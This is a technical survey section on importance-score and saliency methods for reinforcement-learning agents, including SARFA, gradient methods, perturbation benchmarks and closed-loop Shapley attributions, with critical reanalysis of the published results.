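*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) introduces a score designed specifically for the chosen action. In one of its chess positions, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and a rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse. An earlier score by Rahul Iyer and colleagues measures the fall in the chosen move's Q-value, so it marks the queen as important. Removing a black pawn on c6 hardly affects the move to b6 but makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a score based on the whole policy marks the pawn as important.

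Their method, Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), tries to exclude both pieces. For each feature, it compares the original state s with a state s′ that lacks the feature:

1. Apply softmax to the Q-values of all the actions that are legal in both states. Let P be the result for the chosen action.
2. Calculate how far this value falls: Δp = P(s) − P(s′).
3. Apply softmax again to all the actions except the chosen one, which gives R(s) and R(s′).
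4. Measure how much the removal rearranges these other actions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence: D = Σ_a R(s′, a) · log[R(s′, a)/R(s, a)].
5. Convert D into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative values.
6. Combine the two quantities with the harmonic mean: S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

The harmonic mean is low if either quantity is low. Suppose three moves have original Q-values of 3, 1 and 1, and the first move is the one to explain.

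| Piece removed | New Q-values | Fall in the chosen Q-value | Half the squared change in all Q-values | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, which helps every move | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Knight, which supports the chosen move | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Pawn, which holds back another move | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 |

SARFA handles the queen correctly but only slightly reduces the pawn's score, which would be 0.48 if K were 1. Whether the pawn should score at all depends on the question being asked. The pawn is a reason to prefer the chosen move to the move it holds back, and the difference between the two moves' Q-values would show this.

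The definition of K is worth checking in any description or implementation of SARFA, because the appendix by Huber and colleagues sets K equal to D, which reverses its meaning. With that definition, the knight in the example would score 0 and the pawn 0.32. The original formula also needs a rule for negative values of Δp, which occur when removing a feature makes the chosen action more attractive. With K = 0.5 and Δp = −0.4, the formula gives −4, although scores are supposed to lie between 0 and 1.

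### Where SARFA is flat

Because SARFA uses softmax, its scores change little when one action has a large lead. With two actions, K is always 1. If removing a feature halves the chosen action's lead from 10 to 5, its softmax value falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993, so Δp is 0.007 and the score is 0.013. If removing another feature reduces a lead of 1 to 0, the score is 0.38, even though the lead shrinks by only a fifth as much.

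The scores also depend on the units of reward. With a lead of 0.04, as in Seaquest, removing a feature that accounts for the entire lead gives a score of only 0.02. Multiplying the rewards by 100 makes the lead 4 and the score 0.65, but an agent that always picks the highest Q-value behaves as before. Dividing the Q-values by a suitable constant before the softmax would help, but someone has to choose and report that constant. The plain difference between two Q-values scales with the units, so the ranking of features stays the same.

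### Evidence from chess and Atari

Puri and colleagues asked 40 chess players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000 to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a map that explained the move of the chess program Stockfish.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Score by Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
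| Fall in the chosen Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper describes the maps in the last row as slightly better than none, but its own figures show that players did much worse with them than without maps. SARFA's maps clearly helped, but each map explains the solution, so one that highlights the right pieces gives players a hint. The study therefore measures how useful the hints were, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

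A second test has the same limitation. Three experts marked the pieces that mattered in 100 puzzles, and SARFA reached an area under the curve of 0.92, which is the probability that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than an unimportant one. The result was the same after the researchers removed an unimportant piece from each position. The harmonic mean of the two quantities also matched the experts better than either quantity alone or their average, geometric mean or minimum.

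The Atari evidence consists of example frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. SARFA's maps highlight smaller areas than the blur score's, but that does not necessarily make them more faithful.

Unlike gradient-based methods, perturbation works on Stockfish 10, which searches through moves with hand-written rules and has no gradient. But removing pieces cannot show that an empty square matters, and it can create illegal positions, so the researchers never removed a king. Removing pieces one at a time also misses redundant defenders.

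### Finding programming errors with guided backpropagation

Rosynski and colleagues compared several gradient-based methods on agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients highlighted important objects along with a lot of noise, and the researchers considered them very poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients during the backward pass, gave the clearest maps and highlighted the same objects in most frames.

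Gradient maps also helped the researchers find mistakes in their own code. One agent scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as many as a comparable network, so its score did not suggest a bug. Separate maps for its two streams showed that the advantage stream had learned something, while the value stream's gradients were strong but chaotic. The researchers found two errors there: a wrongly connected layer and a fault where the streams joined.

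Another agent failed to learn, and the gradient from its output to its input was zero. Checking one layer at a time showed that the first three layers were learning but the recurrent layers above them were not. Replacing the recurrent layers with a different type solved the problem. An ordinary gradient would also have been zero, so this diagnosis did not depend on the guided version.

According to Rosynski and colleagues, the objection that guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector does not seem to apply to agents. Their results do not settle this, because a method can respond to a broken stream and still be insensitive to which action the agent chose, and the original objection concerned the layers that turn features into a decision. The two streams did produce different maps, which is some evidence for the method, but the researchers judged the maps by eye.

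They looked for a link between the chosen action and maps from Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients. They expected the maps to highlight the fish that the submarine was avoiding or aiming at, but saw no connection. For now, guided backpropagation seems useful for checking whether each part of a network has learned to detect anything, but not for explaining a particular move.

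### Integrated gradients from a hidden layer

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) made a stronger case for gradients by explaining the state value in terms of objects instead of pixels. The agent played CoinRun, in which a character avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the state value is roughly the time-discounted probability of reaching it.

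They applied integrated gradients (IG) to the activations of the third of five convolutional layers, with a layer of zeros as the baseline. They used ten steps, at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. On average, these points are closer to the actual activations than to the baseline, so if the state value were the square of a single activation, its score would be 10% too high. Using the midpoint of each step would give the exact score in that case.

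They then grouped the layer's channels with non-negative matrix factorization, which describes the scores as combinations of a few recurring patterns. Several patterns corresponded to objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. A positive score means that the object raised the predicted chance of success. In one case, the prediction dropped from 94% to 85% for a single time step, and the scores showed that this was because the network had mistaken the crouching character for a buzzsaw.

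To check the patterns, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored one pattern at a time, and tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels that each version failed because of each hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
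| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly affected the intended hazard. The rise in the last column may be because enemies can change direction. This is better evidence than a convincing heatmap, because it tests a prediction about behaviour. But the edit did not make the agent completely blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. The edits test what a pattern represents, but not whether its score in a particular frame has the right size or sign.

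The signs of the scores were sometimes surprising. In one frame, the buzzsaw pattern had a positive score at one position and a negative score next to it. The researchers' best guess is that correlated features cause this. If a coin and a long wall always appear together and should jointly raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions make the same predictions, but the second gives the wall a negative score. Scores were also hard to interpret in unusual frames, such as the one with the mistaken buzzsaw.

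The method also depends on the agent having recognisable features. Hilton and colleagues used few convolutional layers to make the network easier to interpret, and they trained it on very many different levels. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 84% for 100,000 levels. These judgements were subjective, and the raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

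### Comparing the methods

The costs below are for one frame of 80 by 80 pixels, with blurs five pixels apart.

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the state value or advantage | How sensitive is this output to small changes in each pixel? | 1 forward pass, 1 backward pass per output | Noisy maps, and scores near zero where the output is flat |
| Blur score of Greydanus and colleagues | How much does blurring a position change the logits or the state value? | 257 forward passes for both maps | High actor scores for changes that leave the policy the same |
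| Change in a logit gap after a blur | Does this detail favour action a over action b? | 257 forward passes | Depends on the choice of b, and may reflect noise if the gap is tiny |
| SARFA | Does removing this feature make the chosen action less attractive without rearranging the others? | 1 forward pass, plus 1 per feature | Nearly flat for clear decisions, and sensitive to the units of reward |
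| Guided backpropagation | Which objects does each part of the network respond to? | 1 forward pass, 1 backward pass per output | Little evidence that it explains the choice of action |
| IG from a hidden layer | Which detected objects raise or lower the state value? | About 10 forward and backward passes | Unexpected signs, and no clear objects if training levels vary too little |

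## Testing importance scores for reinforcement-learning policies

Viewers can easily make up explanations for a saliency map over a video game, because they already have ideas about where a good player should look. Researchers can test these maps much as they test maps for classifiers, by planting a cue, randomizing the network or restoring pixels in order of importance. They can also change the state of the game and let the agent keep playing.

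### Hint pixels at the top of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur score by adding a shortcut to Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They took a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most probable action in a few "hint" pixels at the top of every frame. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels held random values, so they had to use the game itself.

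After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the agents that had learned to use the hint pixels from the control agents by watching them play. The blur maps separated the two groups in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the first group. The control agents are important because blurring small bright dots like the hint pixels changes them a lot, so a poor method might highlight them for every agent.

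The researchers also showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The rise for the control agent was seven people, from 11 to 18. No comparison group watched the videos twice without maps, so some of the change could come from the second viewing. The students' other answers suggest that the maps caused most of it. Without maps, 67.7% thought the agent with hints relied mainly on the ball, while the same percentage named the hint pixels when they had maps.

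This is good evidence that the blur score can find a strong cue at a known place. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because these agents learned by imitation rather than from reward. The paper also does not report scrambling the hints to confirm that the agents needed them. The researchers tested only the blur score, so a gradient map might have found the hints just as well.

### Randomized networks and restored pixels

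Huber and colleagues compared perturbation methods more broadly. They used DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values, to train an agent on each of four Atari games (Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite). They tested occlusion, the blur score, SARFA, LIME and RISE on 1,000 states from each game.

In the randomization test, the researchers counted a map as unchanged if only its sign had changed. Most methods' maps changed considerably. The main exception was the blur score, whose maps depended little on the output layer until the researchers scored only the chosen action. Using black circles instead of a blur made hardly any difference, so the problem was the scoring formula.

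A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a blur changes the last hidden layer by Δh, and the output layer multiplies this change by a matrix of weights W. The original score is then

½ · ‖WΔh‖²

If W consists of independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ², the expected score for n actions is

½ · n · σ² · ‖Δh‖²

The expected ranking of screen positions therefore depends only on how much each blur changes the hidden layer's activations. A trained output layer gives a similar ranking if it uses the hidden units fairly evenly. The score for a single action is w · Δh, where w is that action's row of weights, so its size and sign depend on what the output layer has learned.

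LIME's maps also stayed similar on one of the three measures, which compares edges. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME divides a picture into the same regions for every network, so the borders between regions never move.

Their second test, insertion, started from a screen that was either black or filled with random pixels and restored 84 pixels at a time. They tracked the Q-value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects the state value, and that action's advantage, estimated as its Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. The table gives the average area under the curve for Pac-Man. Higher values are better, but only values in the same column are comparable.

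| Method | Q-value, from black | Advantage, from black | Q-value, from random pixels | Advantage, from random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur score | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
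| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, one of three versions | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches does very well when the test starts from black, but worse than random scores when the test starts from random pixels. Occlusion with grey patches shows the reverse pattern. Grey is the average of the random pixels, so each version seems to do best when the test hides pixels in much the same way as the method does. SARFA with a blur has the same problem, since it does well only in the random-pixel test.

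The best method also depends on which output is being explained. In Pac-Man, occlusion is best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, provided that the filling suits the test. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the score display, but the other methods' maps often did. The score indicates how well the game is going, but a player does not need it to choose a move.

No method did best on every measure, and Breakout did not fit the pattern. Versions of LIME did best there on most measures, though the results varied greatly between states (the highest average was 7.48, with a standard deviation of 9.6). In the main comparison, random scores beat every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders when the test started from random pixels. This happened even though the settings should have favoured the methods, because Huber and colleagues had chosen them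 from 4,918 combinations by their results on the same kind of insertion test, using a small set of states.

They did not include any gradient-based method. They say the perturbation maps depend on the weights about as much as maps from the best gradient-based methods did in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, but those experiments used image classifiers. The benchmark can help someone choose between perturbation methods, but it gives no reason to prefer them to gradient-based methods.

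### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Blurring part of the screen creates a picture that the game would never produce. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) instead changed the game's state using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers move objects and edit the score, and then draws the screen as usual.

They first surveyed how researchers use the maps. In 11 papers, researchers had used saliency maps to make 46 claims about agents, and only three of those claims had further evidence. None of the 21 claims based on gradient maps had any. Some claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. In one of the three tested cases, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorized its route. They placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent ignored it.

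Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim in three parts: which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. They wrote and tested three such claims about their own agents.

The claim about Breakout was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel through the bricks and to aim the ball at it. In the original frame, the blur map strongly highlighted the tunnel. If the claim were true in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the tunnel's score fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right of the screen, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return.

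The second claim concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the agent's maps highlighted the displayed score. A possible story was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on its usual route. The researchers altered the display in four ways while the agent played:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
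- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes reduced the reward the agent collected, by different amounts, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the display followed nearly the same course as in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps, which mask one object at a time, and −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps. For gradient maps it was 0.26 to 0.29 in the three cases reported. Even the largest of these accounts for only about 8% of the variation. (The paper calls all but one of the object-map correlations insignificant, but its own table shows that three of the four are significant. They are weak, not absent.)

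The third claim was that the Amidar agent's attention to an enemy increased as the enemy approached. For each of five enemies, the researchers measured the correlation between its saliency and its distance from the player, first during normal play and then after repositioning the enemies. A negative correlation means that an enemy's saliency was higher when it was nearer.

| Map | Normal play | After moving enemies |
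|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blur | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 for every enemy |

For the blur maps, all five correlations during normal play support the claim and are statistically significant, although the paper describes them as a lack of correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies, the sign varied between enemies, and only one of the five correlations was significant. A viewer could therefore have seen a real pattern but been wrong about its cause. The zero correlations for gradient maps are doubtful evidence because the paper also gives them p-values of 0, which a correlation of 0 cannot have. These zeros may reflect missing or constant values.

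These experiments refute people's explanations of the agents' behavior more clearly than they refute the maps. As Huber and colleagues point out, a wrong hypothesis can come from a faulty map or from a viewer who misread a correct one. The Amidar maps correctly marked the score display as important, since changing it made the agent play worse, but they could not show how the agent used it. In Breakout, the agent may have learned to respond to a tunnel only in certain places. If so, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves.

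Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. Greydanus and colleagues used them this way with weak Pac-Man agents, which seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, where they found that the agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The missing penalty could plausibly explain the behavior, and they could have tested this by adding one and retraining the agents.

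### Gradients and perturbations on the same agents

Few studies have directly compared the two families on agents. Greydanus and colleagues compared them on one frame, and Atrey and colleagues measured both in Amidar without asking which was more accurate. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and they repeated their main findings with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of the blur score.

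They added up the scores within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the totals over 50 fixed inputs rather than interpreting single maps. The averages form a profile of how each agent's importance scores divide among objects. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in the profile must come from a change in the network's weights.

In Breakout, they compared four training algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN learn the value of actions and store past experience for reuse. A2C and PPO train an actor and a critic on recent experience. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the total score in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in the others. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

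Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

An agent whose reward fell from 400 to 20 would have a Δr of −0.95. During training, Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of these agents. The profile had predicted which agents would fail, even though some of the agents scored equally well in the normal game.

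The researchers suspected that the stored experience was the cause, so they trained more agents with smaller replay buffers. The bricks' share fell towards 25%, and the DQN agents coped better with the new colours. The effect on QR-DQN was smaller.

A second experiment used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward. In another, the agent also earned points for hitting the second. When the researchers tested trained agents in situations where they could hit either ball but not both, the agents mostly went for the ball that accounted for more of the score. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this.

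The four attribution methods agreed on the main patterns but not on the details:

| Finding | LRP | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Blur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN agents favour the bricks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A2C and PPO agents give the bricks a low share | Yes | Yes | Share inflated | Yes |
| Pong agents favour the ball that suits their reward | Yes, most distinctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
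| Share of the score on the background in Pong | Lowest | Over 60% | Over 60% | Over 60% |

SmoothGrad's result for A2C and PPO is the most useful disagreement because changing the bricks' colour provides an independent check. The change barely affected how those agents played, so the higher share for the bricks was probably misleading. Beylier and colleagues suggest that importance from the ball or the score display spread into the bricks, and that averaging then amplified it. The check is imperfect because an agent could use the bricks' positions but not their colour.

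The evidence for one finding was weaker. In a simulated reaction task, a virtual arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen. The buttons had higher importance scores in agents trained with moving buttons than in agents trained with fixed ones. The difference was significant with LRP (p = 0.009). Gradients gave a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant at the 0.01 level, and the researchers did not try the other two methods.

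They prefer LRP partly because it focuses on objects, but this shows only that its maps look plausible. For the Atari and Pong agents, they mostly used the rule that keeps only positive contributions, which Sixt and colleagues found insensitive to the class in deep classifiers. The networks here are much shallower, which should reduce the problem. The agreement with other methods and the behavioural tests support LRP better than the sharpness of its maps does.

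The LRP profiles trace importance back from the network's output, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur profiles start from the last hidden layer, which the actor and critic share in A2C and PPO. An object could strongly affect that layer because the critic uses it, without influencing the agent's choice of action. Doubling the ball's size also raised its share of the importance, even before training. The profiles are therefore safer for comparing agents on the same images than for ranking the objects within one image.

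Agreement on these broad patterns makes them less likely to be artefacts of one method. It does not show which family of methods is more faithful, because the study did not include a removal test of both families on the same agents.

### Equal deletion scores with different explanations

Even among gradient-based methods, a good test result does not always settle the explanation. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applied plain gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT to networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time. The paper does not name the training algorithm, but it describes a reward and uses RL4CO, a reinforcement-learning library for such problems. It covers six network variants, with 50 customers in each problem.

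The deletion test altered the customer with the highest score and checked whether the network chose a different next stop. With plain gradients, the choice changed in 46% to 52% of steps, and the averages for all three methods were within two percentage points of one another. But the methods attributed the decisions to different kinds of information. For one of the three architectures, gradients gave about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while IG gave more than 40% to delivery time windows. DeepLIFT gave the largest share to the state of the route so far.

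Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because it altered whole customers rather than individual features. Two methods can get the same result by picking the same customer, one because of its demand and the other because of its time window. Finding out which is right would require changing demands and time windows separately.

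The test also lacks a random ranking for comparison. Its control is a network with random weights, which changed its choice in 12% to 27% of steps. This comparison shows that the trained networks respond more strongly, but not how often altering a randomly chosen customer would have changed their choice.

Retraining also changed the importance scores. Networks trained from different random starts agreed on the most important customer only about half the time, but they agreed on the most important kind of information in 63% to 99% of cases, depending on the variant. A dispatcher could therefore trust a statement about a kind of information, such as time windows, more than one about a particular customer, at least for the more stable variants.

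Afifi also used gradients to propose changes and then tested them on the network. The method takes the gap between the logits of the chosen customer and the best alternative, and divides it by the gradient of that gap with respect to one feature. If the gap is 2 and falls by 0.5 for every extra minute in a time window, the method estimates that four more minutes would close it. The program makes this change plus 5% and reruns the step. With at most three attempts per step, it found a change that worked in 32% to 49% of steps. A failed attempt does little harm because the rerun reveals the error before anyone relies on the estimate.

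The study did not include a perturbation-based attribution method, so it cannot show whether occlusion would have agreed with any of the three.

### Effects that arrive through later states

All the scores so far describe the network's output at one moment. An agent's action also changes what the agent sees next, so the size of a change in one action doesn't determine how large its consequences are, or whether it has any.

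An importance score based only on a policy's immediate action can misjudge which inputs affect the outcome. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup when its camera fails for an instant. If this happens early in the reach, the next movement shifts by 10 centimetres, but the arm sees the cup again and corrects its course. If it happens just before contact, the movement shifts by only 1 centimetre, but the gripper knocks the cup over. The early image gets a score ten times as high, although only the loss of the late one affected the outcome. Gradients have the same limitation as occlusion because they also measure only effects on the current output.

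Explaining a Q-value instead of an action helps only partly. A Q-value can reflect later consequences that the network has learned to predict. But the Q-value may be wrong, and it is based on the agent seeing normal inputs from then on. A feature can also change the Q-value without affecting how the agent plays, as the score display might in Pac-Man.

The alternative is to let the agent continue with some of its inputs missing and measure what it achieves. SVERL, a method that Beechey and colleagues published in 2023, uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature of a state contributes to a policy's long-run performance. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, apply a similar idea to OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images, the arm's own position and a written instruction. For each task, their method works as follows:

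1. Record a successful run and divide it into phases wherever the arm's movements change markedly.
2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block, such as the wrist camera in the second phase.
3. Put the blocks in a random order and restore them one at a time, with the remaining blocks replaced by neutral inputs such as an average image or an empty instruction.
4. After each restoration, run the whole task again from the start and record whether it succeeds.
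5. Repeat with 128 random orders and average the change in success due to each block.

The model receives new observations during every run, so an early mistake changes everything it sees afterwards.

Suppose the camera images are split into two blocks, early and late, and a policy succeeds 90% of the time with both, 50% with only the early images, 80% with only the late ones and 10% with neither. The early images add 40 percentage points if restored first and 10 if restored second, so their Shapley value is the average, 25. The late images add 70 or 40, so theirs is 55. The two values sum to 80, the difference in success rate between having all the images and having none.

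The late images add 70 points without the early ones but only 40 with them, so the two blocks partly substitute for each other. In real tasks, Kim and Park found that when two blocks overlapped in this way, replacing the early one made the later one about 3.3 times as valuable. An input can therefore look unimportant when it alone is removed, only because the model recovers using later inputs.

In 25 of 30 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation problems, the most important input changed between phases. A single score for the camera would hide this. The arm could also recover and finish the task without returning to its original path, so a changed trajectory does not prove that an input was necessary.

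In their tests, closed-loop scores, which come from complete runs, identified the information a task needed more faithfully than scores from the immediate change in action. Closed-loop scores should have some advantage if the comparison is based on success, because they are themselves averages of success. Success is still the right measure for someone who wants to know what the robot needs to finish the job.

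The main drawback is the number of runs. Three phases and four inputs give 12 blocks, and each random order requires 13 runs, including one with every block replaced. For 128 orders, this means 1,664 complete attempts at a single task. Using gradients instead would be difficult because success is a yes-or-no outcome and its derivative would have to pass through the simulator as well as the network.

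An average camera image is an unusual input, so the policy may fail partly for that reason rather than because information is missing, although Kim and Park also tried grey, blurred and noisy replacements. The boundaries between phases also stay at the times set by the original run, so if an altered input delays the arm, the "grasping" images may be removed while it is still reaching for the cup.
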